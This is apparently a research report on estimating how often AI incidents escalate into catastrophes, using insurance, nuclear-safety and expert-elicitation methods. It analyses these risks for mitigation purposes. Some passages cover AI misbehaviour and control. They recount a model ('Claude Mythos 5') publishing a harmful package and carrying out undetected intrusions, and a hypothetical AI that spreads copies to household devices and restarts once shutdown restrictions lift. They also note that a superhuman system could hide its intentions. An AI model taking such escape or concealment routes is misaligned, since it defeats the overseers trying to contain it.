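The extra precision depends on the power law continuing beyond the data. With an α of 1, the largest of 100 losses would typically be around $100 million, so the analyst assumes the pattern holds for losses ten times larger than any on record. It may not hold for ransomware, for example, because ransom payments can't greatly exceed what victims can afford. A curve fitted to ransomware losses might therefore predict too many catastrophes.

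It might also predict far too few catastrophes, because the people who cause the largest losses may have different motives from those who cause smaller ones. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) says that attackers who want money mostly go after peripheral targets, where they can make a profit, while those who want to do harm go after the systems that everything else depends on.

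Suppose that out of 10,000 attacks, 9,999 are for profit and cost less than $100 million each, while one is sabotage and costs $10 billion. The worst 1 in 10,000 of losses is then entirely sabotage. An analyst who has seen only the attacks for profit could fit a curve to them perfectly and still learn nothing about sabotage. Collecting ten times as many ransomware reports wouldn't help, because the bias comes from the attackers' incentives and not from a small sample. The paper's proof assumes that every attack for profit costs less than every successful act of sabotage. Real losses probably overlap, which would make the problem less extreme.

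The value of α also affects whether anyone can insure against the losses. If α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average loss. Real losses can't be infinite, but the average of the recorded losses will keep jumping as larger ones occur. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous losses account for most of the expected total. With a heavy enough tail, selling more policies increases an insurer's exposure to catastrophe faster than it increases premium income.

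Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 showed that purely actuarial methods, which rely on past losses, were inadequate for pricing extreme events, according to *Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Catastrophe Insurance Tail-Risk Pricing* (2026). Insurers turned to models that simulate the storm or earthquake, then the damage to buildings, then the claims. They can check parts of these models against weather records and engineering tests. For AI, *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds no historical data on catastrophes from which to estimate how strongly extreme losses cluster across customers. It suggests drawing on evidence from cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates.

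### Inventing the catastrophes

If the record contains no catastrophes, experts can use hypothetical ones. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost.

Carpenter and colleagues take their model for this from terrorism insurance. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. No such attack had ever happened, but the request specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, so insurers could look up which of their customers were inside the affected area. The program mainly asked for losses, whereas Carpenter and colleagues also want probabilities, which are harder to estimate from such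 details.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Each new story moves an event from the third group into the second. An estimate based only on past events leaves out the second and third groups. They call this the Lucretius problem, after Nassim Taleb's term for the belief that nothing worse than the worst known event can happen.

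The underwriters' figures go into a frequency-and-severity model, of a kind insurers already use. In its simplest form, the total loss by time t is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events by time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. Events occur at random at some average rate, and each loss comes from a probability distribution. Carpenter and colleagues extend this to several types of catastrophe, each with its own rate and distribution of losses, and add a term for smaller, continuous changes in risk. After each round, the organisers publish the story and the revised estimate, then write another story. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to be independent. This seems wise, because someone who has spent weeks on a story may come to believe it.

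This process estimates the catastrophe frequency (F) directly. To get q, an analyst would have to divide F by a separate count of incidents. Suppose underwriters give an AI-assisted attack on a power grid a 1 in 200 chance per year, with a 50 percent chance that it costs more than $1 billion. They give an attack on a payment network a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, with a 90 percent chance of passing the same threshold. Then:

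F ≈ 1/200 × 0.5 + 1/1,000 × 0.9 = 0.0034 per year

If 1,000 incidents begin each year, q is about 3.4 in a million. This estimate covers only two stories, and leaving others out makes it too low. Each new story that doesn't overlap with the others raises F, so the estimate of q depends partly on how many stories have been written. Overlapping stories make the estimate too high, because adding their probabilities counts the same catastrophe twice.

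Deciding how specific a scenario should be is also difficult. A bomb on one particular corner at 11 a.m. on a given Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so an underwriter has to estimate the probability of a broader class, such as radioactive bombs in large American cities. People also tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues argue that putting numbers on stories can restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters have to give an implausible story a low probability. That works only if they can tell which stories about AI are implausible.

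### Estimating an attack step by step

Instead of asking for the probability of a whole catastrophe, an analyst can divide the path to harm into steps and estimate each one. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed the most detailed public example. In the method that Murray and colleagues describe, risk is the product of three quantities:

risk = how often the chain of events begins × chance that the whole chain succeeds × harm if it does

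For deliberate misuse, researchers can estimate the frequency of attempts by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each one makes per year. They can break the chance of success down into the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network, gaining wider privileges and stealing data.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware against small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. They first estimate the risk without AI. Starting from about 700 known or assumed ransomware affiliates, they narrow the number down by size of group, type of target and method of attack, until about 10 groups are left. Each makes about 200 attempts a year, 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim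 about $0.8 million in ransom and recovery:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

The plausible number of groups runs from 1 to 40, and the number of attempts per group from 75 to 500.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts what would happen if attackers had an AI model that could solve problems up to a certain difficulty from two public sets of hacking tasks. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. The ransomware model alone required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

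A computer then draws a value for each quantity from one expert's range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many thousands of times with different draws and experts. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of results instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the estimated harm. For the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' 5 to 95 percent range for harm was $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. Their range for the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is the quantity most like an escalation share, was 0.4 to 15 percent. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

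Even with better numbers, the ransomware model would not give q for a $1 billion catastrophe, because it estimates the average cost of a successful attack, not the share of attacks that cost that much. The average only limits that share. If successful attacks cost $815,000 on average, at most about 1 in 1,200 can cost $1 billion or more, since a higher share would by itself push the average above $815,000. The true share could be anywhere from zero to that limit. The average comes from surveys of ordinary ransomware attacks, so if they missed a rare disaster, both the average and the limit would be too low.

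The experts' ranges don't solve this problem, because they describe how unsure each expert is about the average, not how much attacks differ from one another. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risk when losses are heavy-tailed, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, which is closer to what a limit on q requires.

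The cyber models also assume that attackers can get round an AI model's safeguards, and they don't estimate in detail how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks. Anyone using them to find out whether faster detection lowers q would have to add those steps.

Some evidence suggests that expert review can catch bad inputs. The researchers secretly changed 3 of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But the test involved only one reviewer and one model, and it shows only that the false figures looked wrong to an expert, not that the original ones were right.

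### Scoring near misses

Reactor regulators also have very few disasters to count, so they study events that could have become disasters. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme to find "accident precursors" among the events that plants report. Analysts put each event into a risk model of the plant and calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage. The NRC treats an event as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in 1,000,000, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

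Suppose, as a simplified example, that a plant loses power from the grid while one of its two diesel generators is broken. The other generator starts, and nothing else happens. The analysts keep the broken generator broken, but they don't assume that the working one was certain to start. If it fails 1 time in 50, and operators then fail to restore power in time 1 time in 20, the score is:

1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000

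Without this rule, every near miss would score zero, because the remaining safeguards did in fact work.

An incident can score high without a visible accident. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had corroded a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The lining held, but the NRC estimated the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

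An AI regulator could score each incident by its chance of becoming a catastrophe. The average score would be an estimate of q, the share of incidents that become catastrophic, even if no catastrophe had ever happened. Suppose that of 1,000 incidents in a year, 990 score 1 in 1,000,000, nine score 1 in 10,000 and one scores 1 in 100. The scores add up to about 0.012, so q is about 1.2 in 100,000. The worst incident contributes 84 percent of that. If another analyst scored it at 1 in 1,000, q would fall to about 3 in 1,000,000. Regulators would therefore do better to examine a few serious incidents carefully than to score all 1,000 roughly.

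To calculate the scores, analysts would need a model of what could have happened next and a failure rate for each safeguard. The NRC has risk models of individual nuclear plants and decades of records on pumps, valves and generators. Nothing comparable exists for AI. To score the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, an analyst would have to know how often a repository's defences take a day instead of an hour to remove such a package, and how many more systems would have installed it by then.

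A developer could replay part of an AI incident hundreds of times in a simulated environment, whereas nobody can damage a reactor hundreds of times to see what happens. In Anthropic's replays, the research model that had stopped its attack usually carried on, so an analyst who assumed that it would always stop would have given the incident too low a score. Replays show what the model might do, but not how quickly a bank would notice the intrusion or whether the attack would spread to other companies.

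### How the NRC estimated containment failure

A precursor score estimates only the chance of core damage. The NRC's study *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, final version 1990) examined five American plants in detail to estimate what happens after core damage. Its estimates of containment failure are the closest reactor equivalent to an estimate of q.

The analysts first grouped accidents by the state of the plant when core damage began, such as whether the reactor was still at high pressure and whether emergency power was available. They then used an event tree, which starts from one event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. The branches covered whether the molten fuel breaks through the vessel while the pressure is high, whether hydrogen burns, and, if it does, whether the pressure exceeds what the building can withstand. Each path ends with the containment either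 intact or failed in a particular way. The chance of containment failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure.

For many of the hardest questions, no experiment or computer program gave a clear answer, so the NRC convened panels of experts, who reviewed the evidence and gave probability distributions. The analysts sampled from these many times, much as SaferAI later did, and obtained a range for the chance of containment failure at each plant. For accidents that started inside the plant, the average chance of early containment failure was about 1 percent at Surry in Virginia, which has a large containment, and roughly half at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which has a much smaller one. A single average for all reactors would have hidden this difference, and a single q for all AI systems could be just as misleading.

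An AI version could start from an incident such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to a payment network. Suppose monitoring misses 1 such intrusion in 10. Staff fail to cut off the agent in time in 1 in 5 of the cases that monitoring missed, and in 1 in 50 of those it caught. If they fail, there is a 1 in 20 chance that losses exceed $1 billion. Then:

q = (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) × 0.05 = 0.0019, or about 1 in 530

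These numbers are invented, but the tree shows what an analyst would have to find out and which improvement would help most. Perfect monitoring would reduce q by only about 47 percent, because staff would still sometimes fail to cut off an agent they knew about.

The NRC's experts had an easier task in some ways than experts estimating this share for AI incidents. They disagreed about how molten fuel behaves, but they could use experiments on steel, concrete and burning hydrogen, and the containment building would be the same a year later. An AI agent may have new abilities in a year, and an attacker can look for the branch of the tree where the defences are weakest.

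### Can anyone check these estimates?

People can compare a flood model with flood records and correct it when it's wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed whether similar models could work for AI. The catastrophes these models are meant to predict haven't happened, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for enough catastrophes to test a model would defeat its purpose.

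The participants doubted that more detailed models would help much. A model with 40 steps may look more rigorous than one with four, but if the experts are guessing at each step, its result will seem more accurate than it is. Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Using AI models as simulated experts adds another problem, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated.

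Of the workshop's doubts, the most important for a limit on q is that many of these methods may give only a lower bound. Analysts can model only some of the ways an incident could become a catastrophe, and the rest would add to the total. A regulator enforcing a limit needs an upper bound that the true share is unlikely to exceed. If a developer's event tree gives a q of 1 in 2,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000, the developer appears to pass, but a few missing branches could easily double the figure. Counting gives an upper bound, but it is loose and holds only if future incidents resemble past ones.

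Researchers can test parts of a risk model even if they can't test all of it. For example, they can give novice hackers an AI model, measure how many complete a difficult task, and compare the result with the experts' prediction. They can also vary each input to see which ones affect the estimate. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions, partly because disagreement between them shows which assumptions matter. They also want developers to record the assumptions behind each estimate and revise the estimate when an assumption fails, for instance after the release of a much more capable AI model.

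Rough models may be good enough for some decisions. Suppose one model gives a 1 in 500 chance that an incident becomes catastrophic and another gives 1 in 50,000, but in both models faster shutdown lowers that chance more than better backups do. A developer could use these models to decide which safeguard to build first, even though a regulator couldn't use them to decide whether the developer meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.

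## What can stop an AI incident from becoming a catastrophe?

AI has nothing quite like a nuclear reactor's containment building, which is already standing when the core melts. Most measures that could keep an AI incident small depend on people acting after it begins, and many of those people don't work for the developer. A limit on the escalation share (q) makes sense only for incidents that such measures can affect.

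Researchers usually discuss these measures as part of resilience. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made resilience one of the four main areas of the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide resilience into resisting a shock, keeping vital services going during it, recovering, and adapting afterwards. They describe current efforts for AI as "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, but their examples are based on threats that didn't involve AI.

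The table sets out the main candidates. The times are rough and vary from one incident to the next.

| Measure | What it acts on | When it has to work | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The delay before anyone responds | Minutes to days after the start | Developers and possible victims |
| Withdrawing access or shutting a model down | The AI system | Before it finishes the task or copies itself elsewhere | Developers and cloud companies |
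| Warnings | Possible victims' readiness | Before the attack reaches them | Developers and governments |
| Patching | Software flaws | Before most attackers can use them | Software makers and everyone who runs the software |
| Offline backups | The length of an outage | Hours to days after the damage | Companies and public services |
| DNA synthesis screening | An attacker's supply of genetic material | Before the order ships | Companies that make DNA |
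| Medicines and quarantine | The number of people who fall ill and die | Days to weeks after a release | Health agencies and hospitals |
| Running services without AI | Dependence on a failed system | Before people run short of power, water or money | Utilities, banks and other operators |

### Stopping the model and warning people

An incident has to be detected before any other response can begin. Automatic defences removed Claude Mythos 5's harmful package after about an hour, but Anthropic took about seven months to notice its earliest known intrusion. Fifteen systems had already installed the package when it was removed. An hour was quick enough in that case, but the model was only trying to pass a test, and a criminal might have done more with those systems.

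In October 2026, three US agencies responsible for standards, intelligence and infrastructure security published ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test advanced AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises these organisations to build ways of quickly blocking or terminating an agent's activity, and to run drills. It also advises them to expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes frequently, and to check that their containment holds before letting a stopped agent resume. The document doesn't report how often such responses succeed, but records of the drills could give a regulator some evidence about q.

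A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, though this may interrupt service for every customer who relies on it. It can't shut down copies that people have downloaded. The *Singapore Consensus* puts downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones, depending on the ability, so shutting down a hosted model may only delay a particular kind of misuse until a downloadable model can do the same. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that once somebody has trained a dangerous system, it is too late to limit training, so controls need to limit how the system is used.

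People may also shut down more than they need to. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) bases its incident response framework on the premise that incidents are inevitable. It warns that an organisation that can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend its whole system unnecessarily. Better records of what each agent did would let the organisation stop the faulty agent and leave the others running.

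Warnings help the people whom the developer can't protect directly. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. The proposal borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Its deadline is much shorter than the 15 days that California usually allows, but the 24 hours start only when the developer discovers the incident.

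### Repairing flaws and restoring services

A case from October 2026 shows that people can patch widely used software quickly, but that it is hard to tell afterwards what the patching achieved. Researchers using AI had found two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects accounts of what followed. Word of the flaws apparently leaked, and Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October. The PHP team released fixes on 21 October, and some websites went offline until their owners could install them. Commentators suggested switching off certain uploads, but a PHP developer warned that only the update would solve the problem.

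*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. But many attempts need not mean many successful attacks, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass attacks by late October. The quick response may have prevented a catastrophe, or the flaws may have been less dangerous than people feared. Irei (2026) was still asking in December, in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, whether the security industry had overreacted. We don't know what would have happened without the emergency patches, so the case is weak evidence of how much patching lowers q.

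Patching also has to keep up with discovery. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, new models abruptly raised the number of flaws people found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. A team that can fix 100 flaws a month would fall behind by 1,000 a month if the number it learned about rose from 100 to 1,100. AI can also help with repairs. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent, which searches for unknown flaws, reportedly helped defenders stop attackers from exploiting one.

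Offline backups and divided networks limit the damage from attacks that patching didn't stop. An organisation that keeps backups offline can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. One that has divided its network into sections can shut down the infected part while the rest keeps running. People have used both against ordinary ransomware, so there is more experience with them than with most measures against AI incidents. But backups won't help much if an attacker has copied a hospital's medical records and threatens to publish them.

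If an AI system that runs a power grid fails, operators may be able to run the grid by hand, but only if the utility still employs people who know how. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to energy, transport and communications while gradually replacing workers, which leaves fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course. They want operators to prepare now, before changes become too expensive. Suppose operators can take over safely in 99 of 100 failures today, but in only 90 of 100 after ten years without practice. Then q, the share of incidents that become catastrophes, has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 even though the AI system hasn't changed, and the developer may exceed a limit on q because of its customers' staffing.

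A plan to keep one service running can also depend on another service. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a bank that can operate without AI may still have to close if its telephone company can't operate without it.

Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Preparing for AI incidents* that few organisations have updated their crisis plans for AI incidents. AI companies have also been planning for the aftermath of a major incident, but the preparation Curi (2026) describes in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* is for a public backlash.

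### DNA screening and medicines

Someone who wants to make a pathogen may need to order custom DNA. Companies that make it can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is mitigation if an incident begins when someone tries to obtain or make a pathogen, although the *International AI Safety Report* classifies it as a way to resist a shock, which sounds like prevention.

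The main weakness of screening is probably incomplete coverage. If the companies that screen handle 90 percent of orders, they may stop fewer than 90 percent of attackers, because an attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen. The *Singapore Consensus* lists worldwide screening among its research priorities.

After a pathogen is released, health agencies can trace contacts, quarantine people and distribute vaccines or antibiotics from stockpiles. These measures have a long record against natural outbreaks, but a stockpile helps only if it contains something that works against that pathogen. AI may speed up the search for new treatments, but it may also help attackers more than defenders. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI could increase it.

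The quality of the response also differs between countries. If hospitals in one country can treat everyone exposed to a pathogen and hospitals in another can't, the same attack may become a catastrophe only in the second, so a developer that sells the same model in both would have a different q in each. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure how well a society could cope with the risks of advanced AI.

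### Including mitigation in a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. Most of it concerns safeguards that make the assistant hard to misuse, but the calculation also has a place for measures elsewhere in society. In simplified form, it multiplies the same three quantities as SaferAI's method:

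R = a × p × D

The risk (R) depends on the number of serious attempts per year (a), the average chance that an attempt succeeds (p) and the expected harm from a success (D). To find how much risk the assistant adds, the developer calculates R with and without it and takes the difference.

Suppose 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without the assistant and a 3 in 1,000 chance with it, even after safeguards. A success kills 5,000 people on average. The assistant then adds:

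(20 × 0.003 × 5,000) − (20 × 0.001 × 5,000) = 200 expected deaths per year

Clymer and colleagues suggest treating societal measures as reductions in D or in the chance of success. If better hospitals and vaccines cut D from 5,000 to 2,500, the assistant adds only 100 expected deaths, even though the developer has changed nothing.

A limit on q might not reflect this improvement. An attack that kills 2,500 people instead of 5,000 is still far above a threshold of 50 deaths, so 3 attempts in 1,000 still become catastrophes. DNA screening that halved an attack's chance of success, however, would halve q. A regulator who also wanted to count the benefit of the hospitals and vaccines would need limits at several levels of severity, like Farmer's line for reactors.

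The safety case also has to show that the developer can respond in time. The imaginary developer allows itself one month to correct a problem, by improving its safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone found a method that defeated all the safeguards at once. Because novices need time to carry out an attack, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough.

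The three-month figure depends on the example's invented inputs and on the assumption that the new method won't lead more people to try. If someone could use the assistant to cause great harm within a few days, a month would be far too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

### Containing an AI system that is out of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out how people might respond if AI systems were operating outside anyone's control. It covers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so the incidents it considers are much more serious than the intrusions of 2026.

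People would first have to detect the incident and verify it, two stages that Gruetzemacher leaves mostly to other researchers. Containment then stops the AI system from operating freely by cutting off what it needs, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Threat neutralisation then makes sure the danger won't return when people restore them. Finally, recovery repairs the damage from both the incident and the response.

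The right containment depends on what caused the incident. If many AI agents react to one another too quickly for people to follow, an automatic circuit breaker can separate them, just as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. People can reset it once they understand the problem. An AI system that deliberately works against people may adapt to their responses, so Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly drastic steps, each kept in force until people have verified that the threat is gone.

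The measures fall into three classes:

| Class | If control is lost by accident | If an AI system works against people | What the response disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human checks | Closer monitoring, isolation, other AI systems sent against it | No more than about one data centre |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Loss of network access and computing power | Cloud services, networks and robots |
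| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and production | Medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

Gruetzemacher proposes using a class of containment only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the containment would do. But the alarm may be false, so the decision also depends on how likely it is to be real. Suppose a real incident would cost $100 billion if nobody stopped it. Switching off one data centre, which would cost $10 million, is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is above 1 in 10,000, while cutting off national networks, which would cost $20 billion, requires a chance above 1 in 5. This is one reason why automatic switches suit small responses better than large ones. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher wants very strong verification and approval from the highest political level, but notes that such confidence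 may be hard to get quickly.

The cost of the response also complicates a limit on q. If a catastrophe is any incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, an incident that people stop with a $20 billion network shutdown still counts as one, even though the shutdown may have saved far more than it cost. If the regulator left out damage from the response, developers could lower their q by shutting down too readily. It would probably be better to record damage from the incident and damage from the response separately.

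Neutralising a threat may be harder than containing it. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits copies of itself across many household devices before people cut it off. A small program monitors the news and restarts the system when it detects that the restrictions are ending. People could keep the networks off or replace the equipment, but either would be extremely expensive.

Stockpiles of food and medicine could make a drastic shutdown less deadly. Gruetzemacher argues that stockpiles would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown, and might deter an AI system from trying to take control. The deterrent would work only if the system could recognise the threat of a shutdown and had something to lose by waiting or failing.

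Nobody has tried most of these measures on a real loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can show how officials might decide, but not whether a shutdown would work.

### How much time each risk leaves

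Mitigation can lower q only if it works before the incident becomes a catastrophe. As a simple model, suppose every incident would eventually become a catastrophe if nobody intervened, after m days on average and with the same chance on each day. A response after r days always stops it. Then:

q = 1 − e^(−r/m)

| Average time to catastrophe | Response after 1 hour | Response after 1 day | Response after 30 days |
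|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 0.04% | 1% | 26% |
| 10 days | 0.4% | 10% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Many cyberattacks are probably closest to the first row. An intruder has to find valuable systems and get into them, and defenders can change passwords or disconnect machines along the way. But an attacker who is already inside a power company's network could cause a blackout within hours, so a regulator shouldn't assume that every intrusion leaves weeks to respond.

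A biological attack may leave months to intervene before the release and much less time afterwards. Ortega notes that 68 people died within six weeks of an anthrax leak from a Soviet laboratory in 1979, more than a threshold of 50 deaths. Doctors can treat some exposed people, but nobody can remove a pathogen from the air or patch it like software. The best opportunities to keep q low therefore come while the attacker is still trying to make the pathogen, as long as someone notices the attempt.

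### Could anyone respond to a superhuman system?

An AI system that was much more capable than people and acted against them might leave them no time to respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose to such a system and wouldn't get a second try. A system that could predict the human response would have good reason to hide its intentions until the response could no longer work. Gruetzemacher cites their book as an example of the assumption that loss of control is unmanageable, and blames this assumption for the lack of research on how to respond.

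Gruetzemacher's reply is mainly about what people do before an incident. The paper accepts that in some cases regaining control would be impossible and planning a response pointless. But it argues that better security could turn many of these into cases where regaining control is extremely costly but possible. The argument builds on work by the American research organisation RAND on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system couldn't overcome.

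For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from equipment under human control, with the check built into their hardware. Power stations could have physical shutdown switches that no one could override through a network, and restarting a station might require two people to be present. An AI system trying to take over would then need riskier methods, such as persuading people to help it, which might fail or expose it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences this strong would also protect against a person or government that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power.

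Defenders need a complete list of the conditions that keep recovery possible. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that experts would have to keep extending and refining the list, and that many of the measures may have little effect unless most countries adopt them. A developer's list of causes can be incomplete too, but here the AI system is an opponent searching for the gaps. It needs only one route that the experts missed, and it may be better than they are at finding one.

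A late response is therefore most promising against a system that is only somewhat more capable than people, or one that has recently escaped and still depends on a few data centres. Gruetzemacher describes such a period as short but urgent. A late response is least promising against a system that already runs much of the economy, because people would have to shut down services they depend on, and could do so only if whatever caused the loss of control hadn't also disabled the off switches.

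If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about such systems, the share of incidents that become catastrophes (q) is close to 1, and the catastrophe frequency (F) is almost equal to the incident frequency (λ). Meta's framework in effect assumes the same about failures of control. A limit on q of 1 in 100 would then be impossible to meet, so it would amount to a ban on any system that could start such an incident. A regulator who didn't want a ban would have to rely on the limit on λ and make it as strict as the target for F. If the target is 1 in 10,000 per year, λ must also be at most 1 in 10,000 per year, however good the backups and hospitals are.

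The regulator would also need to keep these incidents separate from ordinary ones. Suppose 999 incidents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and one more is certain to become one. The expected number of catastrophes is about 2, so the average q is about 1 in 500. The group would meet a limit of 1 in 100, even though nothing could have stopped one of its incidents from becoming a catastrophe.

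## What if the same cause starts an incident and defeats the response?

If one cause both starts an incident and disables the response, that incident is far more likely than the average one to become a catastrophe. In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the power grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted. The lack of power also made it hard for workers to open the vents that relieve pressure in the containment, and a large amount of radioactive material escaped.

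Earthquakes raise the chance of containment failure even without a tsunami. In *Severe Accident Risks*, the NRC estimated that the containment at Surry would fail early in about 8 percent of core damage accidents that began with an earthquake, compared with about 1 percent of those that began inside the plant. A violent earthquake can shift heavy reactor equipment, which then damages the containment. The NRC warned that averaging the chance of containment failure over different kinds of accident can be misleading.

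Less dramatic causes can do the same. At the Zion plant in Illinois, a loss of cooling water could make the seals on the reactor's main pumps leak and also stop the pumps meant to replace the leaked water. The cooling system had spare pumps and valves, but they all fed one pipe. At Peach Bottom, four emergency generators relied on one supply of cooling water. At Surry, the cables for two redundant power systems ran about 8 inches apart in places, so one fire could burn both.

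### Where multiplying averages goes wrong

Multiplying the incident frequency (λ) by the escalation share (q) gives the right catastrophe frequency as long as q is the share of all actual incidents that become catastrophes. The result can be badly wrong if q is estimated from other data, such as drills on quiet days.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one AI incident begins in an ordinary week and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. One week in ten is a holiday week. Attackers know that fewer people are at work, so 10 incidents begin, and each has a 1 in 500 chance. An analyst who averages over the weeks gets a λ of 1.9 per week and a q of 0.029 percent, which together imply a catastrophe about every 35 years. The true figure is:

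0.9 × 1 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 10 × 1/500 ≈ 0.0021 per week

That is a catastrophe about every nine years. The analyst has left out the covariance, which measures how far λ and q rise and fall together:

average of λq = average λ × average q + covariance

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same formula to software flaws. If the code one AI model writes badly is also the code a second model checks badly, more flaws get through than you would expect from the two average error rates.

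Incidents can also differ by cause. Suppose 1,000 begin each year, and 10 of them have a cause that also weakens the response:

| Type of incident | Number per year | q | Expected catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990 | 0.1% | about 1 |
| Shared-cause | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | about 0.6% | about 6 |

Shared-cause incidents make up 1 percent of incidents but over four-fifths of catastrophes. Someone who studied 100 random incidents would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no shared-cause incidents, and would then probably conclude that q was about 0.1 percent. The average also depends on how common shared-cause incidents are. If there were 20 a year instead of 10, q would rise to 1.1 percent, although neither type had become more dangerous.

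### Shared causes in AI

Attackers, their victims and the victims' security teams may all use the same base model. Suppose that model writes a hospital's software and leaves a flaw in it. Attackers may find the flaw easily by asking the same model to write similar programs and looking for the mistakes it tends to make. A security tool built on the model may miss the flaw, because it learned what normal code looks like from the same examples.

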